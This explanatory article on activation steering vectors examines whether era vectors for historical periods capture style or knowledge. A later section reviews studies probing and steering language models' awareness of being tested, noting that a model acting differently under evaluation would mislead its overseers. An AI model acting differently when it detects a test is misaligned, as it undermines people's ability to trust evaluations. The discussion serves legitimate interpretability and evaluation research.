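# Separating style from cognition in activation steering vectors for language models

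## What steering vectors are, and what style and cognition mean here

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. A researcher adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it generates text, and the text shifts towards a concept such as a cheerful tone, the German language, or a historical period. The vector usually comes from example texts, so it can combine differences that the researcher wants to separate. For example, letters from the seventeenth century differ from modern ones in spelling and grammar, but also in what their writers could have known.

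Suppose a vector pushes a model towards Shakespeare's English, and the model also loses its knowledge of telephones. To find out why, we can remove old words such as "thou" and "hath" from the vector. If the knowledge is still missing, the vector held something about the period apart from its language. If the knowledge returns, the old words probably caused the loss. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) use Chinese and English history to ask whether time acts inside a model as a "stylistic filter" or as a "cognitive constraint". They build vectors for historical periods, remove the style and measure what remains.

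### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network processes each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. Each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

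Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so the activation is a running sum. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) explains that steering relies on this sum to carry whatever a researcher adds at one layer forward to every later one.

It also relies on the idea that models represent concepts as directions in this space. Moving an activation along the direction for positive sentiment makes the text more positive, and moving it further strengthens the effect, up to a point. Braun distinguishes a weak version of the idea (some features lie roughly along directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all do), and considers the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. A good deal of evidence supports the weak version, which is enough for steering to work in many cases.

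Two concept directions are entangled when they are not at right angles, so that steering along one also moves the activation along the other and changes a second feature of the model's behaviour. Braun cites an example from earlier work in which steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Some entanglement may come from the concepts themselves and remain however the vector is built, since toxic text, for example, is usually negative in tone.

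### The difference-of-means recipe

The standard way to find a direction needs two sets of texts or prompts, the contrast data. One set, $P$, shows the concept and the other, $N$, does not. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at a chosen layer $\ell$, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} a_\ell(x)$$

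During generation, the researcher adds the result to the activation at that layer for each new token:

$$a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers away from the concept. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, compare $\lambda$ to a fader on a mixing desk. At high strengths the text becomes incoherent, and in one reported case it repeated the word "sadly" over and over.

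Earlier methods searched for a steering vector by optimisation, which was slow. In 2023, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues) showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gives a vector that, when added to GPT-2-XL's activations, makes the model continue "I hate you because" affectionately. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, over 90% of completions of an unrelated sentence contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

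One pair is a noisy sample, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, applied the same arithmetic to labelled text: restaurant reviews, emotional comments from Reddit, and 18,395 sentences of Shakespeare with modern translations.

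### What else the difference picks up

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common on average. Everything else stays in. Imagine a toy model whose activations have only four numbers, each with a known meaning, and average them over a pile of old letters and a pile of modern ones (the figures are invented):

| | Archaic grammar | Religious language | Knowledge stops at 1600 | Talk of the weather |
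|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters, average | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Modern letters, average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The weather cancels out because it appears equally often in both piles. The other three differences all go into the vector, and nothing in the arithmetic marks the third as the one the researcher wanted. In a real model, the vector has thousands of numbers, and none of them are labeled.

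*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for image generation, built from prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Moving along this direction makes the person in the image older but also changes their gender.

Konen and colleagues derived a vector for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews. When a model steered with this vector was asked about a typical family day in 1980, it described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of flavours at dinner. They attributed this to the food topics in the data. But the negative reviews were about restaurants too, so the shared topic of food should have cancelled out. Perhaps happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service, in which case the two sets differed in topic even though both came from the same website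 and the same kind of writer.

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such a difference to measure how much it harms steering. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. They computed their vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept, which is similar to the recipe above. On the skewed data, the vector pointed close to the topic direction (a cosine similarity of 0.849, where 1 means the same direction), and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

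That recovery is encouraging for anyone who hopes to remove style from an era vector, a steering vector meant to move a model to a historical period, because it shows that the concept was still present along with the topic. But Xenos and colleagues had added the topic themselves and had labels for it. Genuine texts from 1600 have both the spelling and the knowledge of their time, and nobody can go back and collect texts that have one without the other.

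### Style, knowledge and constraint

Diallo and colleagues define style as how something is said rather than what is said. Their examples include emotion and persona. For historical vectors, a narrower list of spelling, vocabulary, grammar, register and format is more useful.

Cognition here means what the model treats as known and possible, and how it reasons from there, for instance whether it recommends an oil lamp or a flashlight to someone in the dark. The word is stronger than the experiments need, but the literature uses it, and it doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps what it has learned about telephones. A steered model that "stops knowing" about telephones stops mentioning them where an unsteered model would.

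Cognition here includes both knowledge (what the model can name) and constraint (what it must not name if it is to stay within the period). Suppose a model steered with a vector for ancient China is asked who the famous philosophers are. Naming Confucius shows knowledge, but naming Kant breaks the constraint; An and colleagues count Kant, like the iPhone, as a leak from the future. A reply with a few lines about the moon keeps the constraint but shows no knowledge, while a list of every philosopher from Confucius to the present shows knowledge but breaks the constraint. A single score for "historical accuracy" would not distinguish these failures, so it makes sense to measure the two parts separately.

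The border between style and cognition is harder to draw. One test is to replace the old wording with modern wording and check whether the claim changes. Replacing "thou hath" (an ungrammatical phrase, but one that models do write) with "you have" leaves the claim the same, so the difference is style. Replacing "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed a burning thing gives off, with "oxygen" produces a different theory, since oxygen combines with the burning thing and does not escape from it. By this test, "phlogiston" is knowledge. But it is also an old-fashioned word that modern writers rarely use, so a method that looks for style in the vocabulary of old texts could easily count it as style, and removing that style might also remove some knowledge of chemistry.

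Style and cognition are also hard to separate in real outputs. Konen and colleagues asked a model steered towards Shakespeare to define happiness, and it described a state in which "the soul duly commends itself to the Lord". The word "duly" is style, but the mention of the Lord could be a mannerism of the period's prose or a belief about what makes people happy, and one sentence isn't enough to tell which. Their factual test questions include who invented the telephone, and they found that steering barely changes factual answers. However, they report those scores only for sentiment and emotion vectors, so their results don't show whether steering towards Shakespeare would change the answer about the telephone.

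### Two tools for finding directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds new axes for a set of points. The first axis runs along the direction in which the points spread out most, the second along the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. When researchers apply PCA to the activation differences between many pairs of texts, they get the few directions along which the pairs differ most. PCA ranks these directions only by spread, so researchers still have to check what each one does before calling it "style".

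A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activations from many units, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each unit stands for one recognisable concept, which they could add or remove by itself. Akar notes that steering with these units is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Why the separation matters

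People use steering vectors to control a model and to read it, and a mixed vector spoils both.

On the control side, a teacher might want a historical character who speaks plain modern English but has never heard of electricity. A vector that can produce the ignorance only together with old-fashioned spelling is of little use. It would be worse if a vector seemed to change the model's reasoning but changed only its wording. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether a small Llama model could tell if one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model answered "entailment" every time. It correctly accepted that if Alice is Bob's friend, then Bob is Alice's friend, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to herself. A vector built from successes minus failures raised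 accuracy on the contradiction questions to 100%.

The vector made the model favour the label "contradiction", although the improvement looks like repaired logic. When Yuan and Vlachos then applied the same vector to rules the model had already mastered, accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now reported contradictions where there were none. In the data used to build the vector, success on a contradiction question almost always coincided with the output "contradiction".

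A researcher can also use a steering vector to read a model's activations, by comparing an activation with the vector. A close match suggests that the concept is present. Braun describes how Panickssery and colleagues did this token by token. But if an era vector mostly represents spelling, this comparison detects spelling, and a modern-spelling edition of *Hamlet* would register as a modern text.

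The same doubt applies to any conclusion about what a vector represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, with the answers lettered A, B and C. They kept the vector fixed and shuffled which letter stood for which answer. Under all five shuffles, the vector pushed more strongly towards its original letter than towards the intended meaning. In one shuffle, the push towards the letter fell from 4.63 to 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while the push towards the meaning fell to −0.33.

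On another dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter, and on a third task the result depended on the model. So a vector's name, or its success on the format that produced it, is weak evidence about its contents. Gao and colleagues could find out only because a letter and a meaning are easy to separate. They could relabel the answers and see which one the vector followed. A historical period can't be relabelled so quickly, because its spelling, its piety and its lack of telephones are all reflected in the same texts.

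## Building a vector for a historical era

An and colleagues built their era vectors in four ways, and all four methods produce vectors that include style. At this stage they only wanted to move a model to another historical period, and they removed the style afterwards.

### Models, periods and texts

The experiments used four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-14B-Base, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow requests. The two Qwen models have the same architecture (48 layers, with 5,120 numbers in each activation), so comparing them shows what the further training changes. The main results come from the Qwen base model.

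For each language they used four periods:

| Period | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 450–1150 | 12th century BC – 3rd century AD |
| Middle | 1150–1500 | 4th–12th century |
| Early Modern | 1500–1700 | 13th – early 20th century |
| Modern | 1700–present | early 20th century – present |

These divisions come from historical linguistics and mark changes in language, which need not coincide with changes in what people knew. Style is therefore part of an era's definition before anyone computes a vector. The same label also covers very different dates in different languages. For example, a mention of railways would be an anachronism in an Early Modern English text, but not in a text from the last decades of Early Modern Chinese.

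For each language and era, An and colleagues collected about 60,000 tokens of prose and 30,000 of verse, which together are about the length of a short novel. For Old English, this sample represents seven centuries of the language. The English texts come from archives such as the York-Toronto-Helsinki corpus of Old English prose and the Penn corpora of historical English, and the Chinese texts come from the Chinese Text Project, an online library.

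### Era Charters

The first construction uses no historical texts at all. An and colleagues wrote system prompts (standing instructions that come before a request) that confine the model to the persona of a given era. They call these prompts "Era Charters". Under each charter the model answered the same 15 tasks, and once more under a charter for the present. The era vector is again a difference of means:

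$$v_{\text{CAA}}(t) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in G(t)} a_\ell(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in G(\text{modern})} a_\ell(x)$$

Here $G(t)$ is the set of answers the model writes under the charter for era $t$. CAA stands for contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

The model's tasks include introducing itself, treating a fever, explaining an eclipse, planning a long journey, naming the three most important texts of its era and describing how it feels to sit alone on a moonlit night. In another task, it has to identify a paper-thin object that fits in a pocket and reflects faces and distant scenes. A modern speaker might think of a phone, while a medieval speaker might think of a mirror or a marvel.

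Because the tasks are the same under every charter, their topics should largely cancel in the subtraction. Surface features of the language need not cancel, though An and colleagues argue that they do. Suppose the Early Modern answer to the fever task begins "Take thou of this herbe and seethe it", and the modern answer begins "Rest and drink plenty of water". The subtraction removes the shared topic of fever but leaves the pronoun, the spelling and the verb "seethe", along with the herbal remedy. If the charter brings out old wording in most of the answers, averaging over more tasks will only measure that wording more precisely.

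The answers also come from the model's own picture of the past, which may be a caricature. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Even recent frontier models exaggerated the period's differences from modern norms. They added out-of-place "thees and thous" to dialogue for nineteenth-century novels and could make female characters too pious. If smaller models exaggerate similarly, a charter vector encodes more archaism than the period had, and perhaps more piety.

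Naming the date instead of using role-play keeps archaic wording out of the prompt, but a vector for "the year is 1650" might still bring archaic language with it. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) describes vectors made from a bare year or a phrase such as "the year is 2010", which help a model answer questions like who the current US president is. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (Levchenko, 2026) suggests that a date can bring out old wording without containing any. Levchenko placed a one-line label in modern Italian, naming the century, before sentences from the 1600s. With the label, a small Qwen model predicted the old sentences much better.

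### Mixing in real period texts

The second construction, which An and colleagues call Ensemble CAA, corrects the model's picture of the past with the real thing. They ran the historical corpora through the model, averaged the activations for each era, and mixed the result with the charter vector:

$$v_{\text{ens}}(t) = \alpha\, v_{\text{CAA}}(t) + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{real}}(t)$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. An and colleagues do not report its value, and they describe $v_{\text{real}}$ in two ways: as an average of activations, and as a "mean shift", which suggests that they subtracted a modern average. Without that subtraction, $v_{\text{real}}$ would keep everything that the texts have in common with modern ones, including being in English. It would also probably be much longer than a difference between two averages, and the longer vector has more effect on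 the direction of a sum. If $v_{\text{real}}$ were five times as long as $v_{\text{CAA}}$, an even mixture would point mostly towards the real texts.

On either reading, this step puts much more style into the vector. The charter answers all respond to the same 15 tasks, but real texts from different centuries differ in genre and topic as well as date. For example, much surviving Old English prose is religious, so a vector built from it will lean towards sermons and saints' lives. An and colleagues used similar amounts of prose and verse for every era, which controls for one difference in genre but not the others.

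Genre can matter more than date. Levchenko compared five Italian texts from 1610 to 1689 with modern rewordings of the same sentences. The original wording of an academic preface from 1687 was 3.22 times as surprising to the model as the modern version. The figure was 1.81 for a set of descriptive portraits printed only two years later.

Printing conventions also affect the vector. Early printers used a long s (ſ), which is the same letter as a modern s but gives the model different tokens and therefore different activations. In Levchenko's texts, old spelling and wording raised the number of tokens by about 27.5%, and replacing the long s alone removed roughly 79% of that increase. A seventeenth-century vector built from a scholarly edition that modernises the letter would differ slightly from one built from the original printing.

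Real texts have the clear advantage of containing what people of the period wrote about, including things the model would not produce when asked to play a part. So the mixture may bring in both more period knowledge and more style.

### A curve through the eras

The first two constructions give one vector per era and nothing in between. For the third, Chronological Manifold Projection (CMP), An and colleagues treat the charter vectors for the four eras as points on a path. They reduce the points to a few axes with PCA and fit a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, to the coordinates on those axes:

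$$z(t) = S(t), \qquad v_{\text{man}}(t) = \mu_\ell + U_\ell\, z(t)$$

The curve $S$ gives the coordinates $z(t)$ for any position $t$ on the path. The matrix $U_\ell$ holds the axes and turns the coordinates back into a full-length vector, and $\mu_\ell$ is the mean that PCA subtracted at the start. The position can be a fraction, so $t = 1.5$ stands for a transitional period between two eras. Because $t$ counts eras rather than years, one step may cover seven centuries and the next step two centuries.

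It isn't clear how much this changes the vectors at the eras themselves. Four points vary along at most three axes. If PCA uses only these four points and keeps all three axes, and the curve passes through every point, the spline returns the original charter vectors at the four eras. An and colleagues don't report how many axes they keep. They suggest that the fit filters out noise, which is plausible, but nothing in it filters out style. PCA keeps the directions of greatest spread, and spelling and grammar change enormously between Old and Modern English.

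The fourth construction, Ensemble Manifold Projection (EnsCMP), fits the same kind of curve to the mixed vectors from the second construction. It therefore carries over both the wording of the charter answers and the spelling, genres and topics of the real texts. The main results use this version.

To support the idea of a path, An and colleagues plotted the activations for the charter answers in two dimensions using Isomap, a method that tries to preserve distances along a curved surface. They found that in both languages the points form a smooth curve from Old to Modern, with no separate clusters, and concluded that the model represents time as continuous. The order is interesting because the subtraction did not require it. But language also changed gradually, and Middle English looks more like Modern English than Old English does, so a model that registered only the wording could produce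 the same curve.

### Adding the vector to the model

The usual recipe adds a vector multiplied by a fixed number. An and colleagues scale the step to the activation that it changes:

$$a_\ell \leftarrow a_\ell + \lambda\, \lVert a_\ell \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length. Dividing $v$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lambda$ and the activation's length makes the step a fixed fraction, $\lambda$, of that length. $\lambda$ was set between 0.05 and 0.15. If an activation has length 200 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the step has length 20, regardless of the length of the era vector.

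This rule keeps the push from being overwhelming at a layer where activations are short, or negligible where they are long. The push is small, since a step of 15% can turn an activation by at most about 9 degrees, although it is applied again at every token. Because the rule ignores the vector's own length, an era vector still gets a full-sized step after its style part is removed, which complicates comparing it with the original vector.

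### What the steered model writes

An and colleagues asked the model how one should live a good life. Without steering, the answer was that philosophers had asked this question for thousands of years. With the Early Modern English vector, the answer became advice to know thyself and then "Seeke vertue", in spelling that seems to include the long s. With the Middle English vector, the answer began "In the olde tymes of yore". The Old English vector produced a sentence about keeping good customs.

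The Chinese answers give more reason to think that the content changed too. The Old Chinese vector produced an answer in Classical Chinese that placed filial piety and reverence above everything else and cited the *Book of Rites*. The Early Modern vector produced an answer that described life as short and cited the *Vegetable Root Discourse*, a collection of sayings from the late sixteenth century. Both books fit their periods, and a change of spelling would not introduce these references. An and colleagues interpret such outputs as a shift towards the moral and cosmological outlook of the era.

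That may be right, but citing a classic is also a habit of classical prose. A model that has learned how such texts usually proceed would name the *Book of Rites* for the same reason that it uses the old particles. The English answers are weaker evidence. "The olde tymes of yore" sounds like someone looking back at the Middle Ages, though Chaucer begins the Wife of Bath's tale in "th'olde dayes" of King Arthur. The Old English sentence has a grammatical error, joining a singular adjective to a plural noun in its phrase for "good customs". An and colleagues acknowledge that for periods with few surviving texts, a vector may capture superficial word markers and miss the deeper grammar. They also chose which examples to show and don't report how often the vectors fail.

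### An Old English answer to a Chinese prompt

More surprisingly, the vectors also worked when the prompt was in a different language. When An and colleagues asked in modern Chinese for a poem about a winter storm and added the Old English vector, the model answered in Old English, with ravens and frost. A Chinese prompt with the Middle English vector produced "The wynter storme is so wode" ("wode" means furious). An English prompt with the Old Chinese vector produced a poem in Classical Chinese.

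So the vector was strong enough to override the language of the prompt. An and colleagues take this as evidence for "a unified representation of time and language", and the outputs fit that description well. The outputs fit less well with their claim that the representation is language-agnostic. A vector that encoded only "long ago" should have produced old Chinese in response to a Chinese prompt. This one also encoded a specific language, which is about as large a part of style as a vector could encode.

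The Early Modern vector is the puzzling case. Both sides of its subtraction are in English, so English should mostly cancel, yet the model still answered the Chinese prompt in English ("Thou art beholding unto Winter's fierce tempest"). Perhaps the real-text term was a plain average after all and still encoded English. Or perhaps a push towards "thou" is enough, because the word exists only in English. An even odder printed sample pairs an English prompt and the Old English vector with a Chinese poem about a cold March. This could be an error in the table. If it isn't, the vector pushed the model out of modern English without reliably producing Old English.

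An and colleagues also tried to correct for the difference between languages. They looked for the rotation $R$ that brings the era vectors of the source language as close as possible to those of the target:

$$\min_{R} \sum_t \lVert v_{\text{target}}(t) - R\, v_{\text{source}}(t) \rVert^2$$

The rotated vectors are described as coming purely from the other language's history, but the rotation was chosen partly using the target language's vectors. With only a few eras and thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn the English vectors into near copies of the Chinese ones if the angles within each set are roughly the same. Successful steering with the rotated vectors would then be weak evidence that English and Chinese history have anything in common.

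### The perplexity test

To check that the vectors capture time and not "stylistic noise", An and colleagues measured perplexity, which expresses how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

An and colleagues computed the era vectors from 80% of the historical corpora and tested them on the other 20%. They steered the model with each vector and measured its perplexity on texts from each era. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was relatively low when the vector and the text came from the same era. For instance, perplexity on Old English texts was much lower under the Old English vector than under the later ones.

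This shows that the vectors are specific to their periods, since a vector that only encoded "old" would have helped equally with every early period. Training on historical text does not guarantee such specificity. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on historical text had low perplexity overall but were only weakly specific to a particular period. Only models trained from scratch on one period did best on that period and steadily worse on older and newer texts.

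But a method with no knowledge of the world, such as when the telephone was invented, can pass the same test. Pichel, Gamallo and Alegria (2018), in *Measuring language distance among historical varieties using perplexity*, built models of six periods of Portuguese that only count seven-character sequences. Each period was closest to itself. The medieval model had a perplexity of 2.8 on held-out medieval text, while the distance between medieval and late twentieth-century Portuguese, averaged over both directions, was 7.4. *Measuring diachronic language distance using perplexity* (2019), by the same researchers, extended the method to English and Spanish and again recovered the development that historians of the languages had described.

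Large language models learn far more than letter sequences, so knowledge of a historical period could in principle help them predict text from it. In practice, wording has a large effect even when the meaning stays the same. Across Levchenko's 732 sentence pairs, the seventeenth-century wording was on average 2.42 times as surprising to the model as the modern wording. Adding a label that named the century cut perplexity by an average of 58%, though the label gave no other information about the period. An era vector could likewise act as a label that indicates which kind of language to expect.

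The clearest evidence comes from a model that improved in period style but not in knowledge or inference. Underwood and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on 14.6 million tokens of text from 1875 to 1924, then tested whether it gave the true answer to a question a higher likelihood than several wrong ones. Its score rose from 8.6% to 36.2% on questions that ask for a missing phrase or sentence from a period text, but slipped from 37.0% to 34.4% on questions of knowledge and inference. The researchers explain that the missing passages are long enough for style to determine their likelihood. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, similarly found that a few hundred examples can teach a model fairly good period style, but such tuning is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism.

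The way perplexity is calculated helps explain this. In a hypothetical passage of 100 tokens, 95 depend on wording and five on facts about the period. If steering makes each of the 95 twice as likely, perplexity falls by 48%. If it instead makes each of the five factual tokens ten times as likely and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity falls by only 11%. Most words in most texts are not facts about an era, so an average over all the tokens mainly reflects the other words.

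Translating the held-out Old English texts into plain modern English would make the test more informative. If the Old English vector still made them easier to predict than modern texts on the same subjects, the advantage would have to come from the content, because the old wording would be gone. However, the vector's pull towards Old English spelling might hide this advantage. An and colleagues instead used sentences with the same meaning in different period styles to find the style in the vector, removed it, and counted the anachronisms that remained.

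## Keeping surface cues out of the contrast data

The easiest way to keep period wording out of an era vector is to collect contrast data in which wording and knowledge vary independently. If "thou" appears equally often in the period and modern texts, its effect cancels out, as a shared topic's does. This is worth some effort because skewed topics alone nearly halved the steering score in the experiment by Xenos and colleagues.

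Yuan and Vlachos list a version of this as a possible remedy for their label problem. It would draw successes and failures equally from both answer labels, so that the effect of the label cancels out. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* describes a similar fix for images, in which a language model writes balanced prompt pairs so that age is no longer correlated with gender.

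### Crossing tests with layout

The most detailed example concerns a different concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines how well researchers can detect whether a language model represents being tested. This matters because test results would be misleading if the model behaved differently during tests. Earlier studies trained linear classifiers on activations to tell test questions from ordinary user messages. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold.

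A classifier trained to distinguish test questions from user messages can be almost perfectly accurate for the wrong reason. Test questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while users type freely, so a classifier that detects lettered options would do about as well as one that detects tests.

Devbunova therefore crossed the purpose of a prompt with its format:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
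|---|---|---|
| Test | Exam-style questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark |
| Real use | ShareGPT messages rewritten as exam-style questions | Messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT |

Real users rarely write messages in benchmark format, so Devbunova had to create such examples. The language model DeepSeek-V3 sorted the ShareGPT messages by the kind of reasoning they needed, and Devbunova set aside those that fitted no benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the rest as multiple-choice questions or word problems, with instructions to preserve the user's purpose and avoid any mention of a test.

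Length was another possible surface cue, since the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median user message had 113. Devbunova sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. The matching covered only the benchmark questions and the casual user messages. The MuTual lines are shorter, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer.

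The rewriting also introduced a new cue, because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in the answer. With these answers, a classifier trained on the usual contrast labelled 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%, which shows that they had been masking part of the effect of layout.

### Layout, not tone

Devbunova trained one classifier on the usual two cells (benchmark questions against casual user messages) and another on all four. Both used activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also one of the models in the era study. The table shows the share of prompts that each classifier labelled as tests at layer 24:

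| Training data | Benchmark-format tests | Casual tests | Casual real use | Benchmark-format real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four cells | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The two-cell classifier sorted the prompts almost entirely by layout, and the results were nearly the same at every layer reported. Tone had almost no effect. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages in an impersonal, academic tone but left them in free form, the classifier labelled roughly 0% of them as tests. It labelled 88–91% as tests when the prompts had both the academic tone and benchmark layout, slightly less than with layout alone.

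So the surface cue here was layout, not register. This wasn't predictable, and the cue may well be different for historical texts, since old and modern prose can share a layout and differ in almost every word. Each surface feature therefore needs its own check. Model size may matter too. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that layout and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons that models under 5 billion parameters gave for suspecting a test, but only about 60% near 12 billion.

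### Did the four-cell classifier learn what a test is?

Devbunova concludes that the four-cell classifier "successfully learns the underlying concept", but we'd expect the same scores from a classifier that had learned where the prompts came from. All the real-use prompts began as ShareGPT messages, while the tests came from four other datasets. Devbunova scored the classifier on a held-out fifth of the same data, so those prompts had the same origins as the training prompts. The rewritten messages also share their content with the originals, and Devbunova doesn't mention keeping each pair on the same side of the split.

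The perfect score on the casual tests is suspicious. MuTual tests whether a model can choose the right reply to a conversation, but Devbunova kept only the opening line of each conversation. A person would have little reason to think that line came from a test, so the classifier was probably responding to something else about MuTual, perhaps its short lines. For the same reason, the two-cell classifier's 0% on these lines isn't clearly a mistake.

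A similar problem affects the rewritten user messages. A question with four lettered options looks like a test to people too, and the model can't see that it came from a real chat. The 94.5% figure still shows that layout decides the label, but whether the label is wrong depends on what "being tested" means for a prompt without its history.

Devbunova also tried both classifiers on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. Neither classifier labelled any of them as a test. Although both datasets were new to the classifiers, a general concept of testing should cover at least some of the prompts. But the prompts read like requests from a malicious user, and a person might also mistake them for real use.

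*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It reuses Devbunova's collection but computes the directions from other prompts, so they could not have been fitted to differences between the collection's sources. It measures success by the AUROC, the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real-use prompt, where 0.5 is guessing. In ten Gemma models, difference-of-means directions scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer. Choosing the best layer inflates the result, and the averages over all layers were only 0.46 to 0.60. When Nayan and colleagues had models classify the prompts themselves, the best score was 0.622. Some information about testing may remain after controlling for layout, but far less than Devbunova's second row suggests.

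### From classifiers to steering vectors

Devbunova did not test steering, but the warning about the usual contrast applies at least as strongly to steering vectors. A difference of means keeps every average difference, while a classifier can give zero weight to features that don't help it.

The remedy carries over as well. Suppose that the average activation for casual real use is $m$, that being a test adds a vector $c$, and that benchmark layout adds a vector $f$. The usual contrast gives

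$$(m + c + f) - m = c + f,$$

which mixes the concept with the layout. Averaging the two test cells and subtracting the average of the two real-use cells gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m+c+f)+(m+c)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m+f)+m\big]=c.$$

The layout effect $f$ cancels without anyone having to identify it, but only if the cells have equal weight. If 80% of the test prompts and 20% of the real-use prompts had benchmark layout, pooling them would give $c + 0.6f$. If one cell has its own source, such as the MuTual lines, and that source adds a vector $s$, the result is $c + s/2$. And if layout and testing together have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects, half of that extra effect stays in the vector.

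A good classifier does not guarantee a good steering vector. Nayan and colleagues found that, in one Gemma model, a trained classifier still separated reworded prompts almost perfectly (at least 0.98), while a difference-of-means direction stayed near chance.

Contrast pairs can also hold surface features fixed instead of crossing them with the concept. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They steered with the resulting vector and had another model score the answers from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Without steering, at least 93.9% of answers scored 0. Steering raised the average by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, but only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B.

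A vector from matched pairs can change a model's behaviour but may still represent little more than the word "evaluator", because pushing the model towards that word could also make it talk about evaluations. Heidari and colleagues also tested the direction as a detector, but they acknowledge that the datasets they used differ in topic, style and length. Surface cues could therefore still affect the detection results, even though the pairs were matched.

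### One concept, many wordings

If a steering vector represents a concept, it shouldn't depend much on how the prompts express it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, checked this by writing six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use. One test description mentioned overseers watching a trial, and one of ordinary use mentioned a private everyday chat. Noël placed all 36 pairs of descriptions around identical tasks and computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair in ten models.

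Two directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.9995), but the similarity fell to 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees, when the wordings differed. Only 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. A single task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks made the direction more precise but not more general.

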